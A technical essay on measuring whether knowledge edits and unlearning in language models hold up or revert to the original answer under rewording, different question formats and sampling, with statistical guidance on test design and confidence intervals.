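If an edited model replies "False" to "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", it has rejected the new answer in that format. An unedited model would reply the same way, but the reply alone doesn't establish a reversion because it doesn't name a language. The model may still have French as its answer, it may now favour German, or it may tend to reply "False" to any statement.

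MEMIT scored 37.3% on CounterFact. The other 62.7% covers every reply except "True" among the statements the exclusion rule kept, and it may include replies that were neither "True" nor "False", so it isn't the share of edits that reverted. The same model completed 93.4% of the edit prompts with the new answer. Unless the exclusion rule removed about nine statements in ten, the model must have written the new answer for some facts but not replied "True" when the same answer was given as a statement. Gu and colleagues found a similar mismatch with two of the three editors in their SA-MCQ test.

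A model can also reject the new answer without going back to the old one. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) shows this in longer conversations, where the edited model denied what it had said about the new answer in 22% of samples and settled on neither that answer nor the original. For example, one edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model became confused about this once the conversation turned to his work as a biologist. Conversations add pressure that a single true/false question doesn't, so the 22% figure may not apply to those questions.

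The other two items narrow down what a rejection means:

| English? | French? | German? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | The model accepts the original answer |
| No | No | Yes | The model accepts a third answer |
| No | No | No | The model accepts none of the three, or leans toward "No" |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model rejects the new answer, but its "Yes" to French is weak evidence |

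Only the first row points clearly to the original answer, and it is evidence only of what the model accepts, which can differ from what it would write. In HalluEditBench, the unedited models wrote a wrong answer to every original question but still got some of the other question types right. A tester who finds "No", "Yes" and "No" should therefore ask the edited model directly, "What is Danielle Darrieux's mother language?", and count a reversion in free generation only if it answers "French".

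## Sampling and the probability left on the original answer

Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "English" a 51% probability and "French" 49% writes "English" every time. So does a model that gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. Both models also pass CounterFact's comparison of the two answers.

Most chatbots, though, sample instead of decoding greedily. They draw each token at random according to its probability, so the first model would revert in almost half of its answers and the second in about one in a thousand. To tell the two models apart, a tester needs to know how much more probable the new answer is than the original.

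### From the margin to the odds

A language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of $v$ is

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them. If the new answer $a^*$ and the original answer $a$ are single tokens, the log-likelihood margin at temperature 1 is just $m = z_{a^*} - z_a$, and the odds of new to original are

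$$\frac{p_\tau(a^*)}{p_\tau(a)} = \exp(m/\tau).$$

Of the probability that the two answers hold between them, the original's share is therefore $1/(1+\exp(m/\tau))$.

Halving the temperature squares the odds of the edited answer against the original. This makes reversion less likely if the edited answer is already more probable, but more likely if the original answer is more probable ($m$ is negative).

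Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) report first-token logits from LLaMA2-7B-chat in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*. They put the new facts in the prompt and did not change the model's weights, so these cases only illustrate the arithmetic. Each question also needs a second fact, such as which country a magazine comes from.

| Edit | Logit of new answer | Logit of original answer | Margin | Greedy verdict | Original's share at temperature 1 |
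|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UK's official language is Italian | 20.179 | 19.875 | 0.304 | Success | 42% |
| Marc Cherry is a citizen of Bulgaria | 18.500 | 12.211 | 6.289 | Success | 0.2% |
| France's official language is English | 17.062 | 17.578 | −0.516 | Failure | 63% |

The Italian and Bulgarian edits both count as successes, but the original answer's share is about 200 times larger after the Italian edit. The Italian edit is more like the French one, which failed by half a logit.

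### Repeated samples

Suppose each sample gives the original answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ samples avoid it with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

It is reasonable to treat the $k$ samples as independent if each comes from a new conversation. They could come from one user who asks $k$ times or from $k$ users who ask once each.

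Gu and colleagues report mean margins for the three editors in their multiple-choice study, which lets us try the formula on edited weights. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with every fact treated as if it had the mean margin and the two answers as if they were the only ones possible:

| Editor and prompt | Mean margin | Original's share, temperature 1 | Original's share, temperature 0.5 | At least one original answer in ten samples, temperature 1 |
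|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, edit prompt | 14.40 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| AlphaEdit, paraphrase | 10.94 | 0.002% | under 0.001% | 0.02% |
| RLEdit, edit prompt | 8.17 | 0.03% | under 0.001% | 0.3% |
| RLEdit, paraphrase | 6.65 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 1.3% |
| UltraEdit, edit prompt | 2.95 | 5% | 0.3% | 40% |
| UltraEdit, paraphrase | 0.99 | 27% | 12% | 96% |

With UltraEdit, a paraphrase that passes under greedy decoding would almost certainly produce the original answer at least once in ten samples. Even at temperature 0.5, the chance is 73%. With AlphaEdit, the original answer's share of the probability on the edit prompt is about one in 1.8 million.

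These figures assume natural logarithms and the probability of the whole answer. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but natural logs are the usual default in machine-learning software. Its formula doesn't divide by answer length, which supports the second assumption. With base 10, UltraEdit's 27% would be 9%, and with base 2 it would be 33%. If Gu and colleagues had averaged over tokens and each answer had three tokens, it would be about 5%.

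AlphaEdit's wide margins also came with more damage to the model's answers to unrelated questions. Gu and colleagues measured how far editing moved the log-likelihood of the model's earlier answers to those questions. The average shift was 6.32 for AlphaEdit, 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit.

AlphaEdit's safety does not carry over to other models either. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its margin on the edit prompt was only 3.41, which gives the original answer a 3% share and a 28% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples. UltraEdit's mean margin on the same model was −7.28, so on this measure the original answer was still more than a thousand times as probable as the new one.

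### What the mean margin hides

I wouldn't read any of these percentages as a measured reversion rate. The biggest problem is that a mean can hide the weak edits. Here are four invented sets of 100 edits, sampled at temperature 1:

| Margins of the 100 edits | Mean margin | Original's average share | Facts with an original answer in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 27% | 96% |
| 80 at 5, 20 at −15.05 | 0.99 | 21% | 25% |
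| All 14.40 | 14.40 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 90 at 17, 10 at −9 | 14.40 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, one fact in ten reverts nearly every time, although the mean margin looks safe. Real margins also vary. UltraEdit's mean on Qwen strongly favours the original answers, but the model wrote the new answer for 23% of the edited questions in free generation, compared with 13% before editing. A tester should therefore compute the share for each fact and then average the shares. Gu and colleagues' likelihood measurements took 1.65 minutes, slightly less than one round of free generation, so recording the individual margins would take little time.

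Other answers also take some of the probability. If "English" and "French" together hold only half of it, UltraEdit's 27% share becomes a 13.5% chance per sample, and the chance of an original answer in ten samples falls from 96% to 77%. Temperature changes this total too. Differentiating the formula for $p_\tau$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log p_\tau(a) = \frac{\bar z_\tau - z_a}{\tau^2},$$

where $\bar z_\tau$ is the average logit, weighted by probability. As long as the original answer's logit is below this average, a higher temperature makes it more likely. When the temperature is high enough for unlikely tokens to pull the average below $z_a$, the original answer's own probability starts to fall, and the extra failures are mostly nonsense.

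Answers with several tokens are harder still. At temperature 1, $\exp(m)$ gives the correct odds for two complete answers of any length. At other temperatures it doesn't, because the model rescales the probabilities separately at each token. Take the edit that makes Horacio Coppola the husband of Grete Stern, with an invented original answer, "Walter Schmidt", and suppose that the model has only two choices at each step:

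| | First name | Surname, given the first name | Whole answer, temperature 1 | Whole answer, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horacio Coppola | 60% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Walter Schmidt | 40% | 90% | 36% | 30% |

The original answer leads at temperature 1 but trails at 0.5. Putting the margin into $\exp(m/\tau)$ would have predicted a bigger lead for the original at 0.5.

An original answer in SA-MCQ may be a full sentence. The margin then covers only that exact sentence and no other wording of the same answer, so it can make an edit look safer than it is.

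### Cut-offs and opening phrases

Most software samples only from the most probable tokens, not the whole vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of them, such as 50. Top-p sampling keeps the fewest whose probabilities add up to at least a set total $P$, such as 0.9.

Top-p can remove the original answer completely. If there are only two possible answers and the software applies the temperature first, as is common, the new answer fills the list alone when

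$$m \ge \tau\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

For $P = 0.9$, the required margin is 2.20 at temperature 1 and 1.10 at temperature 0.5. A fact with UltraEdit's average margin on edit prompts, 2.95, would never revert at either temperature, but one with its average paraphrase margin, 0.99, still could. When other tokens also have some probability, the new answer needs a wider margin to be the only token on the list.

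Top-k sampling is less likely to help, because the original answer usually stays near the top. In the three cases from Bi and colleagues, its first token ranked second, fourth and first after the edit, so a k of 50 would have kept it every time.

These cut-offs apply to one token at a time, so an answer removed at the start of a reply can still appear later in it. Suppose the edited Darrieux model starts with "English" 84% of the time, "Danielle" 15% and "French" 1%. Greedy decoding would always start with "English" and never show the original answer. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes "French" but keeps "Danielle". If 60% of the replies that start with her name go on to give French as her mother tongue, about 9% of samples contain the original answer, and a set of ten samples has a 61% chance of containing it at least once.

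Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Leak@k*, in a model trained to forget the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" an average probability of 18%. Once it had started the price correctly, it gave later characters 64% and 86%. These averages seem to come from only the two of 500 samples that leaked the price, but they show how one unlikely token can make the rest of an old answer likely.

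### Repeated sampling of unlearned models

Measuring how often edited facts revert under sampling requires drawing many answers to each edited question. The large free-generation tests of edited models in earlier sections didn't do this, because Yang and colleagues decoded greedily and Huang and colleagues used temperature 0.

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain information without installing a new answer. Their measurements therefore aren't reversion rates for edits, though the method would work for edits too.

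They give each sampled answer a score $S_j$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten information it contains, and define

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Bigr].$$

If the score can only be 0 or 1, this is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples leaks, which for a single question is $1-(1-p)^k$ again. To estimate it, they draw $n = 200$ answers per question. If $c$ of those leak, the estimate is

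$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain a leak. With two leaks in 200, for example, the estimate for ten samples is 9.8%. This uses all 200 answers, so it varies less than drawing ten answers once and checking them.

The clearest results come from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The test has 400 questions about 20 authors that the model, a small Llama 3.2, should forget. A second model checks whether each answer implies the true one. These are the results at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off:

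| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE, which repeatedly samples the model, adds the leaking answers to the list of things to forget, and trains it again.

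The paper concludes that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. This calls for caution, because the retrained model, which never saw the 20 authors, also rises to 62.2% leakage over 128 samples, presumably because it guesses some answers. BLUR-NPO and LoUK end up below that level, so their rise is weak evidence that they retained the facts. NPO ends up 12 points above it, which is better evidence.

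The same issue would arise with the Darrieux edit. A model that had never learned her mother tongue might still answer "French" based on her name, and under repeated sampling that guess would count as the original answer.

NPO's results also show why the repeated-sampling formula needs a separate $p$ for each question. With NPO's average leak rate of 20.6% as $p$, $1-(1-p)^k$ predicts leaks on 84% of questions within eight samples, but the measured figure is 47.6% because some questions leak often and others hardly ever do.

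A single sample per question can hide the change. In a breakdown that matches NPO's totals, 19% of the questions leaked under greedy decoding. With sampling, those questions leaked only 62% of the time, while the other questions leaked 11% of the time. The two changes nearly cancelled out, leaving an average leak rate of 20.5%.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage barely rose with temperature when top-p was 0.2. This is expected, because whenever the most probable token has at least 20% of the probability, the cut-off removes all the others and decoding becomes greedy. With top-p at 1.0, some facts leaked even at temperature 0.2. For example, NPO's worst answer in 128 samples correctly named an author as Moshe Ben-David, whereas at the lower top-p it had named him as Amos Golan. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles,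 raising either setting increased leakage, but top-p again had the larger effect.

### Editing the original answer out

One way to try to widen the margin is to lower the probability of the original answer as well as raise that of the new one. CoRSA does this with its preference loss. *CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar step to MEMIT and PMET.

MEMIT finds a vector $\delta$ that, when added to a hidden state $h$, makes the model produce the new answer. CoME runs the same search with the original answer as the target, which gives a second vector, $\delta'$. Both vectors probably carry some general ability to answer the prompt, so CoME estimates their shared part, $\delta''$, by projecting $\delta'$ onto the direction halfway between them. It then subtracts a fraction of what remains:

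$$z' = h + \delta - \alpha(\delta' - \delta''), \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

It makes this change only in the 20% of entries where the subtraction is largest.

The correction is smaller than it sounds. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ have the same length, $\delta'-\delta''$ equals $(\delta'-\delta)/2$, and in the entries that it changes, CoME therefore produces

$$z' = h + 1.05\,\delta - 0.05\,\delta'.$$

Half of the correction strengthens the new answer and half weakens the original, so a better score doesn't prove that weakening the original caused the improvement.

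Jung and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, with these success rates in per cent:

| Model and editor | Paraphrases | Paraphrases with CoME | Neighborhood prompts | Neighborhood prompts with CoME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 88.6 | 91.1 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 92.8 | 95.3 | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 90.5 | 91.3 | 59.6 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3, PMET | 79.2 | 83.6 | 75.3 | 73.3 |

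Paraphrase scores rise by one to four points, and scores on neighborhood prompts fall by up to two. On zsRE, paraphrase scores rise in three of the four combinations and fall slightly for MEMIT on Llama 3. CoME also needs a second search for every edit, but the paper doesn't report how much time this adds.

The CounterFact scores come from the two-answer comparison, so they don't measure how much probability is left on the original answer. The ablation result is also puzzling, because removing $\delta'$ from CoME should leave ordinary PMET, which scored 92.8% on GPT-J's paraphrases, but the ablated version scored 96.6%, higher than the full CoME.

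A more encouraging printed example is an edit that changed the language of the Spanish newspaper El Correo to English. The edit succeeded on both the edit prompt and the paraphrases, but in free text the Llama model edited with PMET still wrote "English Spanish". With CoME added, it wrote only "English".

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* that the original answer's leftover strength matters. They edited GPT-J with ROME and measured how many standard deviations the original answer's logit stood above the average logit. Questions that relied on facts with higher scores got more original answers and fewer correct ones. The comparison is flawed because they added up the scores of all the edits behind each question, so questions that depend on more edits tend to score higher and are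 probably also harder.

Their editor, KELE, adds a penalty while it computes the edit:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \max(0,\; z_a - z_{(k)}),$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest logit. The penalty disappears once the original answer is no higher than $k$-th, which limits the disturbance to the rest of the model. It also means that top-k sampling with a smaller limit would never pick the original answer as the next token after the edit prompt. The penalty gives no such guarantee for paraphrases.

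### Suppressing the original answer during decoding

Another approach leaves the weights alone and lowers the original answer's score as the model writes. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, call their system LightEdit. (Dahyun Jung is the first author of both this paper and the CoME paper.)

LightEdit stores the edited facts as text. When a question arrives, it retrieves five candidates, and a small classifier picks the relevant ones to put in the prompt. If it picks none, the unedited model answers as usual. Otherwise, LightEdit adjusts the scores for the first token of the answer by subtracting a fraction $\alpha$ of each token's log-probability under the model's prior knowledge.

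The paper's notation is loose, but the method comes from contrastive decoding, which applies such a subtraction to every candidate token. On that reading, if the original answer led the new one by $L$ before the edit, the margin grows from $m$ to

$$m' = m + \alpha L.$$

In the failed French edit from Bi and colleagues, "French" led "English" by 7.055 before the edit and by 0.516 after it. LightEdit's setting of $\alpha = 0.2$ would raise the margin of "English" over "French" from −0.516 to 0.895. Greedy decoding would then give "English", but at temperature 1 "French" would still have 29% of the two answers' combined probability.

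Jung and colleagues tested different values of $\alpha$ with 1,000 edits on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These are the accuracy scores in per cent:

| $\alpha$ | zsRE, edit prompt | zsRE, paraphrase | CounterFact, edit prompt | CounterFact, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 98.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.1 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 98.1 | 79.6 |
| 0.2 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 99.7 | 81.8 |
| 0.3 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 98.1 | 72.5 |
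| 0.5 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 98.0 | 66.3 |

Most of the gain comes from putting the fact in the prompt, and suppression adds about five points on zsRE's paraphrases and nine on CounterFact's. Suppression works best in a narrow range of settings. At 0.3, it already slightly hurts results on CounterFact's paraphrases, and Jung and colleagues warn that other models or subjects may need a different value. Without the classifier, suppression lowered accuracy on zsRE's edit prompts from 90.2% to 89.0%.

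LightEdit stores an edit in almost no time, whereas AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds per edit. Answering takes 0.202 seconds with LightEdit, compared with 0.184 for a model edited with AlphaEdit. The developer also has to train LightEdit's classifier on 1,000 examples and needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide.

Bi and colleagues' method, DeCK, makes a similar subtraction at every token. It runs the model with and without the edited fact in the prompt and contrasts the two predictions, so it must process two texts at once. To keep the subtraction from promoting absurd words, it considers only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. On multi-step questions from MQuAKE, DeCK raised the accuracy of the in-context editor IKE from 31.6% to 54.7% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 34.1% to 46.7% with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

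LightEdit's score on zsRE's edit prompts fell from 95.4% to 84.8% when it controlled every token. However, if it controls only the first token, sampling can still produce the original answer later in the reply. A reply that begins with "French" becomes less likely, but if the model starts with "She", LightEdit does nothing to suppress "spoke French from birth".

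## Putting the test together: sample size, consistency and reporting

A tester learns most by running the checks on wording, format and sampling on the same facts, because the results can then show which change breaks an edit. This plan suits a developer who computes edits from unfinished statements and deploys the model as a chatbot:

| Part of the test | Setting | Control | Answers per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
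| Facts | 200 that the unedited model knows, edited singly or together as in the planned use | Facts nobody edited, to reveal general damage | – |
| Edit prompt | Exact wording, greedy decoding | Unedited model | 1 |
| Rewordings | Ten unfinished statements, most of which change one feature | Unedited model; a reader's check of the meaning | 10 |
| Direct questions | The same ten as questions, with the product's chat template and system prompt | One question as raw text | 11 |
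| Multiple choice | Four options in four rotations | The same items without the original answer | 8 |
| Yes/no | New answer and original answer | A false answer | 3 |
| Sampling | The ten templated questions, twice each, at the product's temperature and top-p | Unedited model with the same settings | 20 |

That makes 53 answers per fact, or 10,600 for 200 facts. The unedited model has to answer the same prompts, which doubles the total. It also helps to write a few spare rewordings, because the known-fact filter will remove some.

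### How much 2,000 answers are worth

Ten rewordings of 200 facts produce 2,000 answers, but the answers about any one fact are correlated. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two of them, $N$ the number of facts and $K$ the number of answers per fact, then

$$D = 1 + (K-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NK}{D}.$$

$D$ is the design effect, the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the average. With a correlation of 0.5, $D = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 2,000 answers give as much information as about 364 independent ones. An interval that ignores the clustering would be less than half as wide as it should be.

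Gaps this large can occur in real benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

The table below compares ways to spend the answers, again with a correlation of 0.5:

| Facts | Answers per fact | Total answers | Effective answers | 95% margin around a reversion rate of 10% |
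|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 364 | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 381 | ±3.0 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 667 | ±2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,333 | ±1.6 points |

Doubling the number of answers per fact adds almost nothing to the effective sample size. With 200 facts, that size can't exceed $200/\rho = 400$, however many answers the tester collects.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs of the same programming problem at temperature 0.3. On about 80% of the problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the intervals by 23% at most. Rewordings differ more than reruns do, so their results are probably less correlated.

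A tester can estimate it from the results. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of fact $i$'s answers that revert, and $s^2(\hat p)$ the variance of those shares across facts. Zhou and colleagues' estimator is then

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad b = s^2(\hat p) - \frac{w}{K}, \qquad \rho = \frac{b}{b+w},$$

where $w$ is the average variance within a fact and $b$ the variance between facts.

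### What to cut first

Adding a fact also costs more than adding an answer, because someone has to compute the edit. If a fact costs $c_f$ and an answer $c_a$, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise use of a fixed budget is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{w\,c_f}{b\,c_a}}$$

answers per fact. By Jung and colleagues' timings for AlphaEdit, a fact costs about 76 times as much as an answer. With $\rho = 0.5$, where $w = b$, the best number is about nine, or six if the unedited model answers every prompt too. Ten rewordings are therefore reasonable, though this counts only computing time and not the work of writing them.

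When compute is short, repeated verdicts from a judge model should be the first thing to go. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The second sample of each prompt can go next, then the question formats the product won't use, then some of the rewordings. The facts and the unedited model's answers should be the last to go.

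For yes/no items, a tester can also read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of sampling answers, which, as Miller points out, eliminates sampling noise. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores is a mistake because it changes the behaviour under test. It can also make the average less precise. In one of Miller's examples, going from temperature 1 to 0 triples the variance between questions.

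### Intervals, and what a count of zero allows

A bootstrap over facts gives an interval for almost any score in the plan:

1. Draw 200 facts at random from the 200 tested, with replacement, and keep all of each fact's answers together.
2. Compute the score on this new set.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

To compare two formats, the tester computes their difference inside step 2, so that each draw uses the same facts for both.

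If no answer reverted, every bootstrap draw gives zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual normal-theory interval collapses in the same way, and that both kinds tend to be too narrow on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that stays sensible near zero. Each fact either passes every prompt or doesn't, so the Wilson formula applies directly to the share of facts that pass.

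For a count of zero, there is a simple bound. If $n$ independent answers include no reversion, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives a bound of 0.15%, while using the effective number of 364 gives about 0.8%. The second figure is more realistic but still rough, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing zero reversions. The tester also can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no reversions.

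The safest bound counts each fact once, however many rewordings it has. If 200 facts are each tested on ten rewordings and none reverts, then at most about 1.5% of similar facts would revert on at least one of their ten. The overall reversion rate across rewordings can't be higher than that, however strongly the results for the same fact are correlated.

All these intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of facts, not the choice of wordings. If every fact uses the same ten templates, resampling the facts gives no information about how the model would perform on an eleventh. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions it represents. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, advises evaluators to specify which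 measure they use.

### Consistency across prompts for one fact

Two facts can each get the new answer on six prompts out of ten and still behave differently on the other four. A simple measure of consistency is the chance that two different prompts about a fact, picked at random, get the same label. If $n_c$ of the fact's $K$ answers have label $c$ (new, original or neither), that chance is

$$C = \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{K(K-1)}.$$

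| New | Original | Neither | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 64% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 47% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 38% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The last fact is perfectly consistent because it reverted every time, so $C$ is only useful alongside the three counts. $C$ also slightly overstates consistency, since it counts "German" and "Italian" as the same result.

Across a whole set of facts, $\rho$ measures how consistently each edit holds or reverts when the wording changes. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same correlation to measure how consistently AI agents perform when they repeat a task. For edits, a value near 1 means that each fact either holds or reverts almost regardless of the wording. A value near 0 means that reversion depends on the prompt, and a developer might then prevent much of it by computing the edit from more varied text.

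### KnowledgeSmith's conflict rate and residual belief

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a conflict rate, the share of queries on which an updated model supports incompatible statements. For example, the model might say in one context that Paris is the capital of Germany and in another that it is the capital of France. They intend the conflict rate to complement "residual belief", which concerns whether prior knowledge survives the update.

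The paper doesn't give a formula for residual belief, and the work it cites for the term is about a message-passing algorithm. The nearest thing it defines is residual retention,

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_{\text{after}}(x) = y_{\text{before}}(x)\bigr],$$

the share of related queries $Q$ that the model answers as it did before the update. This equals the reversion rate if every query in $Q$ should now have a new answer. In practice, though, Luo and colleagues estimate it from accuracy on multi-step questions.

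They had GPT-4o build graphs of linked facts in biology, economics, history and physics, and turned these into four-option questions. Some questions ask for a fact directly or in reverse, while others introduce a dispute ("Some sources claim 1952, others 1953. Which is correct?"). They updated 13 models, with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using AlphaEdit or ReLearn, an unlearning method that in this study also trained the models on a replacement fact.

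Editing tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to spread to facts that should have changed. Editing also produced more conflicts among related facts, though the paper shows the conflict rates only in a chart and doesn't discuss them. In a separate test with free-form answers, the old answer persisted in 20% of failures after editing and 35% after unlearning, and contradictions appeared in 30% and 12%, respectively. The editing categories add up to 130%, so one output can evidently belong to several. The 20% figure is still within the range of 12% to 27% from the earlier counts for MEMIT and ROME.

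Some of the paper's comparisons seem to rest on very few questions. With ten training examples, a Llama 3 model scored 25% after editing and 16.7% after LoRA, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that editing works better with little data. All the unlearning scores in one appendix table are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that test had 24 questions. If this comparison also used 24 questions, the model answered six correctly after editing and four after LoRA, while guessing among four options would get six right on average.

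In the test plan, a fact is in conflict if at least one prompt gets the new answer and at least one gets the original. A fact that reverts on every prompt has no conflict, so a low conflict rate is a good result only if the reversion rate is also low.

### A specimen report

Every figure in this table is invented. The table covers 200 facts, and its Wilson intervals assume a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same fact.

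| Test | New (mean success) | Original | 95% interval for original | Neither | Facts with the new answer every time | Facts with the original answer at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 99% | 0.5% | 0.1–2.8% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Ten statements | 92% | 3% | 1.7–5.3% | 5% | 79% | 8.5% |
| Ten templated questions, greedy | 81% | 8% | 5.6–11.2% | 11% | 56% | 21% |
| Same questions, two samples each | 77% | 11% | 8.2–14.5% | 12% | 42% | 33% |
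| Multiple choice, four rotations | 74% | 18% | 14.2–22.6% | 8% | 55% | 33% |
| Yes/no, three items | 70% | 14% | 9.9–19.5% | 16% | 70% | 14% |

For yes/no questions, each fact gets one verdict based on its three items. The verdict is "new" if all three replies were right and "original" if the model accepted only the original answer. The full report would also list the model, the editing method, the number of edits in the model at once, the exact template and system prompt, the decoding settings, and the unedited model's scores on the same prompts.

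Suppose a film website wants the edited model to answer visitors' questions about actors. An occasional outdated answer would be a nuisance but do no real harm. The row for sampled questions matches this use, and it shows the model returning to the original answer 11% of the time. If the site had decided before the test to accept up to 15%, the edits pass narrowly. The site should also decide whether it can accept the further 12% of answers that are wrong in other ways, since visitors won't care which kind of wrong answer they get. The multiple-choice row matters only if the site plans to run quizzes.

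Now suppose a company edits the model to remove people's old home addresses. A single reversion is then a failure, so the last column matters most. These edits clearly fail, because the original came back at least once in 20 sampled answers for 33% of facts, with an interval of 27% to 40%.

Even if none of 200 tested facts reverted, as many as 1.5% of similar facts could still revert. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 facts with no reversions.

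If the concern is one particular person's address, the company should test only that fact, with as many prompts and samples as it can run, because an average over other facts doesn't show how often that address appears. If the address never appeared in 3,000 samples, each with a prompt drawn at random from a fixed pool, that would put its rate on that pool below about 0.1%. A prompt outside the pool could still produce it, so I would add a filter that blocks the address in the model's output.

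### Available tools

EasyEdit, an open-source package with most of the common editors, is a practical place to start, though no tool here covers the whole plan. In March 2025, its developers added a script for Yang and colleagues' realistic evaluation alongside the older teacher-forced scoring. The script saves a tester from having to build the free-generation step and the judge, but that evaluation doesn't include sampling, the original-answer label or the other question formats.

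CKnowEdit, a Chinese-language dataset that EasyEdit supports, stores the model's earlier wrong answer, the new answer and several rewordings. This is most of the data needed to count reversions, but a tester who edits a different model has to collect that model's original answers.

The framework from Pohl and colleagues combines four editing datasets with LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used collection of general language tests, so it can check the same edited model for damage. Two of those tests, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, showed the clearest differences between editing methods. The framework's main limitation for measuring reversion is that two of its datasets, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, list an original answer for each edited fact but not for their test queries.

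The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can compute the intervals from a table of individual scores. Its `cluster_ci` function performs the bootstrap over facts if the tester gives all answers about one fact the same cluster label and scores each answer 1 for a reversion and 0 otherwise. The library can also correct for the number of comparisons, which matters when ranking several editors. When Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, even with 14,042 questions.
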